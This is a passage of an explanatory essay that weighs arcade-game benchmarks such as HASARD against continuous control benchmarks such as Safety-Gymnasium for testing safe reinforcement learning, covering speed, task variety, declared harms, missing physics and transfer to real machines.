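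*HASARD* also argues that games take little computation to run. In its test on the same hardware, *HASARD* ran at about 54,000 frames a second and Safety-Gymnasium at 180, though each used its own training software. This argument was strong in 2025 but is weaker now that *CRAX* can simulate some robot tasks at a million steps a second.

Variety is a better argument for arcade games. Tomilin and colleagues argue that Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks amount to one task with different robots, and that its navigation tasks all come down to reaching a target without hitting anything. Its moving obstacles either follow set paths or don't react to the robot, whereas many real accidents involve other people, who do react.

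The harms in arcade benchmarks exist only because a researcher has declared them, and the same is true of some simulated robot tasks. Nobody is hurt when a kangaroo punches a monkey or when a simulated robot crosses a circle on the floor, and the circle doesn't damage the robot. Both benchmarks test whether an agent will follow a rule that someone has given it. Critics of arcade games have a stronger case when the robot's cost stands for something an engineer would limit on a real machine, such as its speed or how far a joint bends.

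The lack of physics in arcade games is a more serious weakness. A method that steps in at the last moment can do very well in Assault, where not firing is enough to prevent harm, but fail on a vehicle that needs time to brake. The only good defense of the games is that they were never meant to test this. Continuous control also offers a way to check results that a game like Seaquest does not, since policies trained in similar simulators have sometimes worked on physical robots.

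No published study seems to have tested whether the methods that rank highest on arcade games or continuous control benchmarks cause fewer accidents on real machines. Until one does, a benchmark is most informative about hazards with a similar structure. Continuous control benchmarks are therefore more informative for a robot arm working near people. But a controller that switches pumps on and off, where a mistake floods a tank ten minutes later, may have more in common with an arcade game in which a submarine runs out of air.
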